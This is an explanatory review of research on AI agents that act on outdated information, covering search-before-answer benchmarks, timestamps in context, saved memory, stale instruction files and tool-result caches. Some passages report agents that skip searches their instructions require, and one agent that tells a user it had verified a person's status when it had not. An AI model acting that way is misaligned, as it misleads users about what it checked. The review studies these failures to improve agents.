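Each test item pairs two requests about one event. The direct probe asks about the event, for example whether the painter David Hockney is alive. He died on June 11, 2026. The indirect probe comes from someone who wants to commission a large digital landscape from a veteran British artist famous for drawing on an iPad. An agent that recommends Hockney fails. If an agent gets the direct probe right but the indirect one wrong, it had access to the information.

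The events were 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office listed in Wikidata, an open database. They took place between February and June 2026, after the latest cutoff reported for any of the models. For each event, a language model wrote five indirect probes. Phukan and colleagues then gave each probe three times to the model under test, with search off, and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time. So if the model leaves the person out when search is on, it has probably found the change rather than happened to choose someone else. They used up to 200 of the remaining probes per model for each type of event.

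The filter kept only 9% of the death probes for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores therefore apply to requests where training memory reliably leads to the wrong person. They do not measure how often such requests come up in ordinary use, and failure rates across all requests would be lower.

Phukan and colleagues tested eight models at low and high effort. For most, low effort meant reasoning was off. All eight ran in a shared scaffold with the same search tool, and six also ran in their providers' own scaffolds, which are closer to what users have. The prompt in the shared scaffold gave each model the current date and a knowledge cutoff, and instructed it to search before answering if a fact might have changed after the cutoff or was otherwise time-sensitive. Any model that recommended a dead person without searching in this scaffold therefore did so against instructions.

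The table gives accuracy in the shared scaffold on probes about deaths. An answer to an indirect probe is correct if it does not recommend the dead person for a future role.

| Model | Direct, low effort | Indirect, low effort | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 26.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 35.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 99.5% | 75.5% |
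| Qwen3.7-Max | 73.5% | 31.0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.5% | 78.5% | 100% | 78.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 93.0% | no result | 100% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.5% | 66.5% | 100% | 86.5% |

In the providers' own scaffolds, the median gap between direct and indirect accuracy on deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For people who had left office, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points. A language model graded the answers. It agreed with a human on at least 98.5% of the 200 indirect answers sampled for each type of event.

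### Why the agents missed the changes

Many of the agents that failed had not searched at all. In the shared scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 made no search on 68% of death probes at low effort and 23% at high effort, while no other model exceeded 8%. On probes where it made at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the median of 82% for the other models. Its low overall score therefore seems to come mainly from how rarely it searched. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the probes it searched on may also have been easier.

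Each model had its own set of probes, so Phukan and colleagues also compared five models on 200 death probes that were in all five sets. At low effort, GPT-5.4 skipped searching on 58.5% of these probes and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 56.5%, while the three models with downloadable weights skipped it on at most 30%. At high effort, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of death probes, with a median of 16 queries. Its indirect accuracy on its own set of probes rose from 35.5% to 94.5%.

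Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures in the shared scaffold into four types:

- **No search, or an unrelated one.** No query could have revealed the change. Qwen3.7-Max searched for Hockney's iPad landscapes but not for whether he was alive, and called him the "undisputed master" to commission.
- **Indirect search.** A query could have revealed the change but did not ask about it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for whether the film-maker Alexander Kluge was still active, not whether he was alive, and found a podcast announcement that his production company had made before his death.
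- **Explicit but ineffective search.** The agent asked the right question and failed to find the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for whether the engine builder Ed Iskenderian was "alive 2025", found reports of his birthday celebrations, and told the user it had verified his status. He had died in February 2026.
- **Reasoning error.** The agent had the new information and still gave the old answer. GLM-5.1 retrieved a report of the American footballer Craig Morton's death and then recommended him for a museum project.

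Only some of these failures are stale-information shortcuts. GLM-5.1 had already run the search that returned the report of Morton's death, so its error saved nothing. Failures with no search or an unrelated one fit the definition best, since the agent could have checked and did not. Such cases made up at least 75% of failures on deaths in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort. For people who had left office, failures were more evenly spread, and a median of 50% involved no explicit search for the change.

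Higher effort helped almost entirely by making agents search for the change. Across the seven models with results at both settings, higher effort reduced "no-search or unrelated" failures on deaths by an average of 28.9 points and raised indirect accuracy by 28.1 points. For people who had left office, the figures were 9.1 and 9.4 points. None of the other three failure types changed by more than 5 points for any model. Kimi K2.6 did not improve on deaths because it already searched for most of the changes at low effort.

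Pressure to save money or time could explain this pattern, since effort settings limit how much work a model does. But higher effort also gives a model more opportunity to detect that its answer depends on someone being alive, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. A missing date can't fully explain the pattern, because the shared scaffold stated the date, though some models may have failed to use it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, put "2025" in its queries about Kluge and Iskenderian, who both died in 2026.

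The models searched more readily when a request depended on who held an office than when it depended on whether someone was still alive. This suggests that models take some account of how often a fact changes, since officeholders are replaced routinely and a death is much rarer for any one person. But someone who has died cannot fill any future role, so Phukan and colleagues argue that an agent should consider both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it.

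All eight models came out between February and May 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. *FinCutBench* includes some of the newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but with tools off, so it tests what they remember, not whether they search when they should. A later training cutoff would remove these particular deaths and departures as test cases, but more will happen after any cutoff.

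An agent can also check every fact behind its recommendation and still miss a change. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks where to go on safari next month, when a drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve. The agent might search, confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it. It would find the problem only if it already knew about the drought or thought to check for one.

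## Reusing earlier results within a conversation or task

An agent that has looked something up can give a stale answer later, because the result stays in its context after the facts have changed. Scaffolds can record when each result arrived, but in most tests agents use these timestamps poorly.

### Why old results look current

Before each step, the scaffold sends the model the history of the task, including every tool call and result. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, point out that these results are snapshots that don't update when their sources change. They call a result stale if it is still in the context but reading the same source again would return something different.

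When the traveller in the flight example asks her second question, three hours after the first, the context contains her first question, the model's request to the status service, the service's reply giving a 6:40 departure, the assistant's answer, and her new question. Unless the scaffold adds timestamps, this text would be the same if she had waited only ten seconds. The service's reply appears to answer her new question completely, so the model is likely to repeat it. A timestamp on the reply alone would not be enough, because the model also needs the current time to work out the reply's age.

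### The TicToc test

Cheng and colleagues named this problem temporal blindness and measured it with a dataset called TicToc, first posted in October 2025. In each conversation, an agent has already called a tool, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the pause before the last question. The table gives the average pauses.

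| How fast the information changes | Scenarios | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, such as airline baggage rules | 29 | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately, such as hotel rooms | 25 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly, such as a stock order book | 22 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

In the last question, the user may repeat an earlier question, ask the agent to compare two earlier results, ask about one item on a list, or ask for a calculation based on an old figure. In some scenarios the agent can also take actions, such as booking a golf tee time, and the earlier result may be a failed booking. An agent that relies on that result may turn the user away even though a slot has since opened.

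OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the conversations from hand-written examples. After automatic and manual filtering, 1,864 conversations remained, with three pauses each, for a total of 5,592 samples. At least five people rated each sample from 0 (the agent should answer directly) to 3 (it should call the tool again). Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 samples with clear ratings, averaging below 0.5 or above 2.5. The paper reports two classes of 1,112 and 1,904 samples, but its description of which is which contradicts its own scale.

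This uncertainty doesn't affect the main score, the normalized alignment rate (NAR), because it gives both classes equal weight:

NAR = ½ × [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

When people preferred a new tool call, a sample counts as TP if the model made one and FN if it didn't. When people preferred a direct answer, a sample counts as TN if the model gave one and FP if it called the tool anyway. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its NAR is 50%, the same as random guessing.

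Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, the best scored just above 55%. Low scores were inevitable here because the three versions of each conversation gave the model identical input. With a timestamp on every message, some larger models improved, but none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time, so that the model didn't have to calculate it, helped only a few models, and by no more than 4%.

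Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not a new call was needed. If models used timestamps as people do, they would make fewer calls when a new one wasn't needed. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the pauses were similar, which suggests that they treat the number of turns as a rough sign of how old earlier results are.

Reasoning before answering made little difference to the open-weight Qwen3 models. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time, such as "date" or "hour". Some smaller models also acted against their own reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning favoured a direct answer in a quarter of all samples where it then called the tool, and this mismatch accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls.

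Pressure to save money cannot explain all of this. Ministral-8B called a tool on nearly every sample, even where people thought a call was pointless. OpenAI's models and the Qwen models usually answered directly, which could partly reflect training that discourages calls. Cheng and colleagues did not vary the price of a call, so TicToc can't show how much cost contributes.

The human votes show what people considered sensible, not whether any fact had changed, so the scores are not rates of wrong answers. The annotators also had more help than the models. They saw the elapsed time on screen and had instructions to weigh it against how fast the information changes.

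### Prompting and training

Cheng and colleagues then gave the models similar guidance. A one-line reminder that the environment might be dynamic and that time had passed had little or no effect. A longer prompt gave examples, such as soil that is still wet five minutes after a reading but needs measuring again after four days. The longer prompt substantially improved the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but helped most other models slightly or not at all.

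Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They also required a wider margin between the two when annotators agreed more strongly. The required margin is |S − 1.5|, where S is the average vote, so it is zero for a tie and 1.5 for a unanimous verdict.

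All five models trained this way improved greatly after one pass through the training data. They were small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The training data covered 50 scenarios and the test used the other 26, so the models could not have improved just by memorising which topics need a fresh call. But both sets came from the same process for generating conversations and collecting votes, so the gain might be smaller in real conversations.

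### Knowing the date without using it

A year later, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested newer models on a related problem. In one of their conversations, a user books a medical check-up for May 6, with instructions to fast beforehand. On June 5, she returns and asks how to plan her evening. The agent can call a clock tool but has no record of whether she attended the check-up.

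Su and colleagues collected 940 responses from five models to synthetic Chinese conversations like this one. When the question did not include the date, the four models that displayed their reasoning called the clock in 93.5% of responses. But in 42 of the 92 answers where a model had called the clock and the appointment had already passed, it still treated the appointment as upcoming.

The models' reasoning traces usually mentioned the date. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses given after the appointment, across several versions of the test. In 116, the reasoning stated that the date had passed, but the answer treated the appointment as still to come. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 cases, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84. The error was no less common after a longer absence. When the scaffold supplied the clock reading automatically, the error rate rose from 18 of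 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

The agent had the current date and still gave outdated advice, so these errors are not stale-information shortcuts. The remedy was to do more of the inference for the model. In 118 matched pairs, putting the date in the question reduced from 71 to 28 the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming. In 123 pairs, adding a note that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to zero. About half of the answers with that note used wording associated with a completed appointment, some of it hedged, although nothing in the record showed that the user had attended.

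The note worked far better than the statements of elapsed time in TicToc, probably because it left the agent less to judge. A date is enough to show that an appointment's scheduled time has passed, but an agent told that a hotel price is three hours old still has to judge whether the price is right.

### Saved memory

Many agents also save information between sessions, so they can reuse an old result weeks later in a new conversation. The scaffold typically searches the saved notes for those closest in meaning to the current question. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale note can remain highly relevant to the question, so a search by relevance still retrieves it. For example, a customer's old address is as relevant to a question about deliveries as her new one.

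*When Does Memory Help?* measured what happens when a saved fact changes. In one of its customer support tasks, the user and agent agree on a partial refund in one session and revise the amount in another. In a later session, the agent has to pay the latest amount. Its tools cannot retrieve that amount, so it can succeed only by using its memory.

The study compared several ways of storing memories across three models and three types of work. Designs that replaced old information did well. A store that overwrote each fact when it changed succeeded 70% to 100% of the time, and a summary that a language model rewrote after every session succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Retrieving notes by similarity succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of work, because it returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet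 5, similarity retrieval succeeded 75% of the time, while the overwriting store and the summary both succeeded every time.

Even when the latest value was among its retrieved notes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini didn't act on it in 25 of 55 cases (45%). The true rate may be somewhat lower, because a human check found that the automatic scoring sometimes missed a value that the agent had used in a different format.

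To measure the harm from stale records, the researchers added outdated entries to the memory at a rate of 30% in the customer support tasks. The success rate fell by 25 percentage points for a hybrid of the overwriting store and similarity retrieval. It fell by 20 points for the overwriting store alone, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hybrid also did worse than the store alone on updated facts, because similarity retrieval brought back values that the store had already replaced.

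Giving the agent full transcripts of all earlier sessions solved the updating problem for the three main models, but on the simplest support tasks it cost 2.7 times as much per session as having no memory. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time with full transcripts. It quoted the revised refunds correctly but sometimes asked for a supervisor to confirm them, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages. A real business might want that check, although the benchmark counts it as a failure.

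No tool in these tasks could supply the missing fact, so relying on memory was not a shortcut. A support agent would be taking a shortcut if it used a saved note for a customer's address when it could look up the address in a database.

A saved fact can also go out of date without anyone correcting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds. For instance, a user says he cycles to work, then mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The researchers tested each system by asking whether the old fact still held, asking a question that assumed it did, and making an ordinary request that depended on the new situation.

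The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change in 92% of direct questions, rejected the outdated assumption in only 30% of questions that contained one, and used the new fact in 71% of ordinary requests. When the change followed only indirectly, as with the broken leg, the three figures fell to 69%, 14% and 55%. The low scores on questions with an outdated assumption matter because people often rely on old results when they ask their next question. For example, a traveller who asks when to leave for her 6:40 flight is assuming that it is still on time.

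Most of the dedicated memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested scored below 10%. The best of these, LightMem, found the related old entry in 60.5% of cases when new information arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The researchers built a prototype that classifies each related memory as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain when new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and from rejecting outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with the prototype still scored only 32% when the change was direct and 43% when it was indirect.

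### Out-of-date instructions for coding agents

Coding agents use instruction files as a form of saved memory. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to record how a project works, but the files go out of date when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a file with an instruction to report messages with a "print" command after every part of the project has switched to a logging system.

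Agents mostly followed the old file. The paper attributes this to scaffolds presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, because models are trained to give instructions priority. An agent can therefore read the current code and still follow an outdated description of it.

The researchers largely fixed this by adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation when the two disagree. Across 40 projects, the two agents then followed the code in nine out of ten choices. The fix does not require anyone to find the outdated file first.

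### Files that change during a task

A file can also change minutes after an agent reads it, because a person, another agent or an automatic code formatter has edited it. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an online shop whose settings file gives free shipping on orders of 100 or more. An agent reads the file, and then someone lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent wrongly answers no, although rereading the file would have shown the new threshold.

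Liu and colleagues used 40 factual questions, with the evidence stored in local files, to measure how often this happens. They altered a fact before the agent read it and restored the original immediately afterwards, so an agent that reread the file would find the right answer. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| What happened after the agent read the file | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
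|---|---|---|---|
| File never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| File changed, no notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| File changed, agent received a notice | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| File changed, agent had to view the differences | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| File changed, scaffold corrected the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice stated only that the file had been modified. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it then reread a file. It was right in only 2 of the 8 cases where it saw the notice and did not reread, and in 4 of the 14 where the notice came only as it was about to answer. The 16 wrong answers in these two groups are nearly pure examples of stale-information shortcuts, because the agent had been warned and could easily have reread the file. However, the groups are small, and the agent may have reread files more often on easier questions.

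Making the agent view the differences helped more but nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 5's token use, from about 590,000 to 1.08 million across the 40 questions. Concord, the system in the last row, used about 503,000. It records which file each piece of text in the context came from. When that file changes, Concord corrects small differences directly in the context. For larger ones, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reread the file.

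The perfect scores come from a narrow test. Every change affected a fact the agent needed, and Concord could detect them all because they went through a single editing tool. It would miss a change made by another program unless developers added a way to monitor for it. The failure rates without Concord cover only cases where an important fact changed, and don't measure how often that happens in everyday programming.

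### How scaffolds block outdated edits

Many coding scaffolds already protect against an agent overwriting someone else's work because of an outdated read. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical method. The scaffold records the time of each read and rejects an edit if the file was last modified more than 50 milliseconds after that time. It then returns an instruction to read the file again. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also rejects an edit if the agent has read only part of the file.

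Modification times are an imperfect guide to whether a file has changed. Clocks on network drives can disagree slightly, which is one reason for the 50-millisecond allowance. *Fix stale edits*, a change to the code editor Zed, applies a stricter rule. It blocks an edit if the file's modification time differs at all from the recorded one, even though a change to the system clock could cause the difference. An unnecessary extra read is less harmful than missing a change and destroying someone's work.

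Claude Code uses a more permissive rule. Its edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. According to Anthropic's documentation, an edit to a file that has changed since the last read can still go through if the old text matches the current contents exactly and unambiguously. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes. If the text no longer matches, the agent has to read the file again. This rule prevents an edit from being refused just because a formatter moved lines elsewhere in the file. But a matching line can still depend on code that has changed, such as a function that now returns a price in cents instead of dollars.

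These rules all apply when an agent edits a file, so none would have caught the mistake in the shop example, where the agent only answered a question. They would also miss an agent that reads a setting in one file and uses the outdated value in another, because the scaffold checks only the file being edited. Zed's developers partly addressed this with a change called *assistant edit tool*, which adds a list of files that have changed since the last read to the model's context. A similar notice in Liu and colleagues' test still left 9 to 17 of the 40 answers wrong.

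Concord corrects the file's text in the context but leaves the agent's earlier summaries, plans and decisions unchanged. An agent that planned a feature around the old shipping threshold could therefore still carry out that plan, even with the new threshold in its context.

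## Caches of tool results and how they expire

When an agent rereads a file or repeats a query, a cache in the scaffold can return a stored copy instead of fetching from the source, so the agent may get the same outdated result again.

### How a tool-result cache works

The cache intercepts each tool call and turns it into a key, a short label that is the same for identical calls. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the key from the tool's name and its arguments, which it puts in a standard order. A request for the weather in New York on May 1 therefore gets the same key whether the model writes the place or the date first.

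The cache then looks for an entry with that key. If it finds one that has not expired (a hit), it returns the stored result. If it finds none (a miss), it runs the tool, passes the output to the model and stores a copy.

Repeated calls can be common enough to make caching worthwhile. Zhai and colleagues found that over 40% of tool calls in a set of film recommendation tasks were repeats. They put the price of a web search at about half a cent and its delay at 0.7 to 2 seconds.

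Suppose a sales agent checks a warehouse's stock of a pump, orders ten, and checks the stock again. The cache keeps stock results for an hour.

| Time | Agent's call | What the cache does | Result the model receives | Actual stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Read the pump's stock | Miss: runs the tool and stores the output | 12 | 12 |
| 10:02 | Order 10 pumps | Passes the order to the warehouse | Order confirmed | 2 |
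| 10:03 | Read the pump's stock | Hit: returns the 10:00 result | 12 | 2 |

The agent acted carefully at 10:03, but it may now promise five pumps to another customer. Nothing in the result shows that it came from the cache. The model might notice that its own order had not lowered the figure, but it would have no such clue if someone else had bought the pumps.

Pan describes a similar failure in *Your Tool-Result Cache Is a Stale-Data Contract You Never Wrote*. An agent used a four-hour-old result to report 142 items available, and a customer ordered an item that had been out of stock since nine that morning. The session record showed a normal call and response, so engineers could easily mistake the error for something the model invented. Pan does not name the company, and the story can't show how common such failures are.

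*HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), the web's caching standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, requires a cache to attach a response's age when it reuses the response without checking it. Pan recommends doing the same for tool results, for example by adding a note that a stock figure is four hours old. The model can then take the age into account, although most models in the TicToc test made poor use of timestamps.

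### Fixed lifetimes

The simplest way to limit staleness is a fixed time to live, or lifetime, of T hours. If a fact changes λ times an hour on average, and hits are spread evenly over the lifetime, the share of hits that return stale data is one minus the crawler's freshness from earlier:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

When cached results have a one-hour lifetime, about 0.07% of hits are stale for a price that changes every 30 days on average, 11.5% for a stock level that changes every four hours, and 68% for one that changes every 20 minutes. A single lifetime for all tools is therefore a poor fit for most of them. According to Pan, most teams still use a single lifetime, often the default in their caching software.

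A shorter cache lifetime means more tool calls. If requests arrive at random, averaging r an hour, a result stored for T hours serves about rT of them before it expires, so the tool runs for 1/(1 + rT) of all requests. At 20 requests an hour, cutting the lifetime from an hour to six minutes lowers the share of stale hits from 11.5% to 1.2% for a stock level that changes every four hours on average, but it raises the share of requests that run the tool from 5% to 33%.

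A web server can send a lifetime with each response, since its operator may know how often the content changes. If the server gives no lifetime, the HTTP standard allows the cache to estimate one, for instance from when the content last changed. The standard also requires a cache without a clock to check with the source at every use. Under that rule, an agent that cannot tell how much time has passed would have to repeat every lookup.

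### Checking with the source

A cache can also check with the server whether a stored copy is still current, which web engineers call validation. The server sends a label with each response, such as a version code or the time of the last change. When the copy expires, the cache sends the label back. If the content hasn't changed, the server replies with a short "not modified" message and the cache renews its copy. Otherwise, the server sends the new version.

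Validation avoids downloading the content again, but the agent still has to wait for the server's reply. For a small result such as a stock figure, validation saves almost nothing compared with a new call.

Web caches normally validate a copy only after it expires. In the pump example, a cache with a one-hour lifetime would not contact the warehouse until 11:00. A server can force a check at every use by marking its responses as already expired, but then the cache no longer avoids any requests to the server.

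The label also tracks the page rather than the answer. Mansoor and colleagues found that only about a third of the page changes they examined affected the answer, so many downloads after a failed validation would leave the answer unchanged. A successful validation shows only that the source has not changed. If the warehouse is slow to update its own records, the cache will renew a wrong figure.

### Serving the old copy first

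*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (RFC 5861; Nottingham, 2010) defined two ways for web caches to keep using expired copies. Under one of these, "stale-while-revalidate", the cache returns the old copy immediately and fetches a new one in the background. The server sets how long after expiry this may continue, so a copy's maximum age is its lifetime plus this allowance.

The method suits a news page with thousands of visitors, because only those who arrive during the refresh see the old version. But an agent may ask only once. It then gets the old result, and the refresh it triggered finishes too late for its answer.

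The other rule, "stale-if-error", lets a cache return an expired copy when the source fails. Nottingham explains that this improves availability, since the visitor gets a page instead of an error. The error might be more useful to an agent, which could then tell the user that it couldn't check the stock. If the agent receives an old copy with no label, the lookup appears to have succeeded.

### Clearing entries after a write

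In the pump example, the agent's own order made the stored figure wrong. The order passed through the scaffold, so the scaffold could have deleted the stock entry immediately instead of waiting for it to expire.

Web caches clear the copy stored under an address after a successful write to that address. But an order sent to one address can leave an outdated stock figure cached under another, so agents need rules for when a call to one tool should clear another tool's cached results.

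*Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes ToolCacheAgent, a system in which a language model writes these rules. The model reads each tool's name and description and labels it "read" or "write". For a read tool, it decides whether the cache may store the results, how long to keep them and which arguments identify the data. For a write tool, it lists the read tools whose results would become outdated and matches their arguments to the write tool's. Deleting order 57, for example, removes the stored details of that order but keeps those of others.

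These rules can fail when the write's arguments don't identify everything it changes. If the agent buys the pumps by confirming a basket, its call might contain only a basket number, so a rule that clears cached results by product number would clear nothing.

*Hierarchical Caching for Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, uses broader rules. Each tool declares which data sources it reads and which it changes. When a tool changes a source, the cache clears the stored results of every tool that reads that source, whatever arguments those tools were called with. This would handle the basket correctly if both tools declared the stock database, but it would also discard the cached stock figures for every other product.

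When sessions have separate caches, the study's procedure clears individual tool results only in the session that made the write. One customer's order would therefore leave the old stock figure in another customer's session until it expired. No clearing rule helps if someone changes the data without going through the cache, as when a warehouse worker removes damaged pumps. The cache then depends on expiry or validation.

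### ToolCaching: speed without a count of stale results

Zhai and colleagues designed ToolCaching to decide separately for each tool call whether to cache the result and for how long. A language model labels the call as either a request for information or a command, and suggests a lifetime for the result. The default lifetimes are 60 seconds for real-time data, five minutes for calculations and one hour for static knowledge. Fixed rules then exclude results with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less from the cache. They also exclude all commands, because if an agent repeated an order and received the stored confirmation, the second order would not be placed.

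This cache would not store the pump's stock level if the model labelled it as real-time data. If the model labelled it as static knowledge, the old figure could remain in the cache for an hour, because the paper doesn't describe clearing stored reads after a write.

For calls that pass these rules, ToolCaching estimates how valuable it is to store the result:

v = w₁ × latency + w₂ × (cost/size) − w₃ × e^(−TTL/τ)

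The system rescales latency, cost and size to between 0 and 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are adjustable, and τ is the average lifetime of stored entries. Slow calls and expensive calls with small results score highest, while the last term lowers the score of results with short lifetimes. A learning algorithm uses these values and past hit rates to choose which groups of calls to store. When the cache is full, the system considers the 10% of entries unused for longest and removes the one with the lowest combination of value and hit rate.

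Caching reduced the time from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds (34%) on 500 film recommendation tasks, and from 15.9 to 12.2 seconds on 113 questions that required a search and then a calculation. In three synthetic workloads of 1,000 calls each, ToolCaching's hit rates were up to 11% higher than those of simpler caching methods.

None of these tests counted stale results. Zhai and colleagues checked the suggested lifetimes for 50 calls and found that 92% matched those chosen by human annotators. But the annotators were also estimating, so the 92% figure measures agreement between two sets of estimates. The staleness term in the formula relies on the same estimates.

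### ToolCacheAgent: wrong results in a replay

*Tool Cache Agent* measured how caching affected speed on similar tasks. The largest gain was on the 113 questions that combined search and calculation, where an agent using Llama 3.3 70B took 15.0 seconds with the cache and 25.4 without it. On HotpotQA, a question set where searches rarely repeated, the gains were only 1% to 6%. Accuracy was the same with and without the cache, but the questions had fixed answers, so the test could not show whether caching causes errors when facts change.

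Unlike the other two studies, this one also counted wrong results. The researchers used the retail tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, and replayed 582 recorded tool calls through the cache. Clearing after writes reduced the number of calls that returned wrong results from 35 to six. The paper attributes the remaining errors to hidden dependencies like the basket in the pump example. One tool changed the items in an order and updated the customer's record, but its arguments did not include the customer's ID.

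Six errors in 582 calls is about 1%, but only cache hits can return stale data. The paper lists 175 hits. If these come from the run with clearing, which the paper doesn't specify, 3.4% of the cached results were wrong.

All the changes in this replay came from the recorded calls. At the reported average of 0.714 seconds per call, the replay lasted about seven minutes, too short for any result with a one-hour lifetime to expire. The test therefore shows how well the clearing rules handled the agent's own writes, but not how well the lifetimes protected it from changes made by others.

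ToolCacheAgent also revises its cache lifetimes as it runs, using hit rates, memory use and the number of entries it has to remove. In a test with changing tasks, it shortened the lifetime for one search tool from an hour to ten minutes and then to one minute because few searches repeated, not because the facts had started changing faster. None of these signals measures staleness, so a popular tool could keep a long lifetime even if its data changed quickly.

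### When the benchmark favours a cache that never expires

*Hierarchical Caching for Agentic Workflows* describes a cache with two levels. The upper level stores the results of a whole sequence of tool calls for five minutes. The questions "Is it raining in Boston?" and "Should I take an umbrella in Boston?" can share an entry because they lead to the same weather call. If the sequence is not in the upper level, the system checks the lower level for each result. Results there last from five minutes for database queries to 30 minutes for weather and up to an hour for some calculations.

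These lifetimes can add up. If a weather result that is almost 30 minutes old becomes part of a newly stored sequence, the upper level can keep returning it for another five minutes.

The researchers ran each of ten configurations 15 times, generating 15,000 queries per run, with simulated tools and about 4% writes. The full system avoided 76.5% of tool calls and cut the average time per query from 0.31 to 0.023 seconds, excluding the language model's time. The table compares this system with two simpler caches.

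| Cache | Speed-up over no cache | Estimated saving in tool costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never expires, no clearing after writes | 16.1 times | 75.2% |
| Up to 512 entries, five-minute lifetime, no clearing after writes | 12.1 times | 72.9% |
| Full system, with expiry and clearing after writes | 13.3 times | 73.3% |

The cache that never expired scored best on both measures. The paper presents it as a theoretical upper limit, but a developer who chose by these figures alone would pick it. A benchmark like this is equivalent to an evaluation that catches no stale answers (q = 0 in the earlier formula).

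The study did not count stale results for any configuration. Its "staleness ratio" is an entry's age divided by its lifetime, so it doesn't depend on whether the underlying fact has changed. According to the paper, the main test covered 160 seconds, less than the shortest lifetime. Judging by the reported time per query, the full system probably took nearly six minutes, still less than many of the lifetimes. When a separate test raised the share of writes from 4% to 30%, the share of calls avoided fell to 61.5%. The paper says this caused no correctness violations but gives no count of outdated results to support that.

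The projected saving was about $415 per million queries, at typical commercial prices. If a stale answer costs the user $5, it cancels the saving on about 12,000 queries. Without a count of stale answers, a developer can't tell whether the cache saves money overall.

### Expiry fields in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to a release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The version released on July 28, 2026 added two caching fields. *ttlMs* gives the lifetime of a stored copy in milliseconds, and *cacheScope* determines whether different users may share it.

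McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed these fields for a server's lists of tools and other features, and for the documents and data that an agent reads as "resources". Servers could already notify connected agents of changes, but only over a connection that stayed open, which many clients and servers had trouble supporting. McCaffrey also pointed out that an agent's software couldn't distinguish a list that changed once a day from one that changed every second.

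Results of tool calls still come without a lifetime. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lists six operations whose results must include the new caching fields, and calling a tool is not one of them. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a weather result contains the temperature and conditions but no lifetime or time of retrieval. A server can optionally add the time when the content was last modified. The warehouse's stock level therefore comes with a lifetime if the agent reads it as a resource, but not if the agent gets it by calling a tool.

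Even when a result has a lifetime, that lifetime is a hint under the MCP specification, because the data can change before it ends. Software may also keep using an expired copy if an attempt to refresh it fails. MCP counts the lifetime from when the software receives the result, whereas the web standard counts from when the server generated or last validated it. If a shared gateway holds a tool list with a five-minute lifetime for four minutes and then passes it on with the lifetime unchanged, the agent's software may keep the list for another five minutes, although a web cache would have only one minute left.

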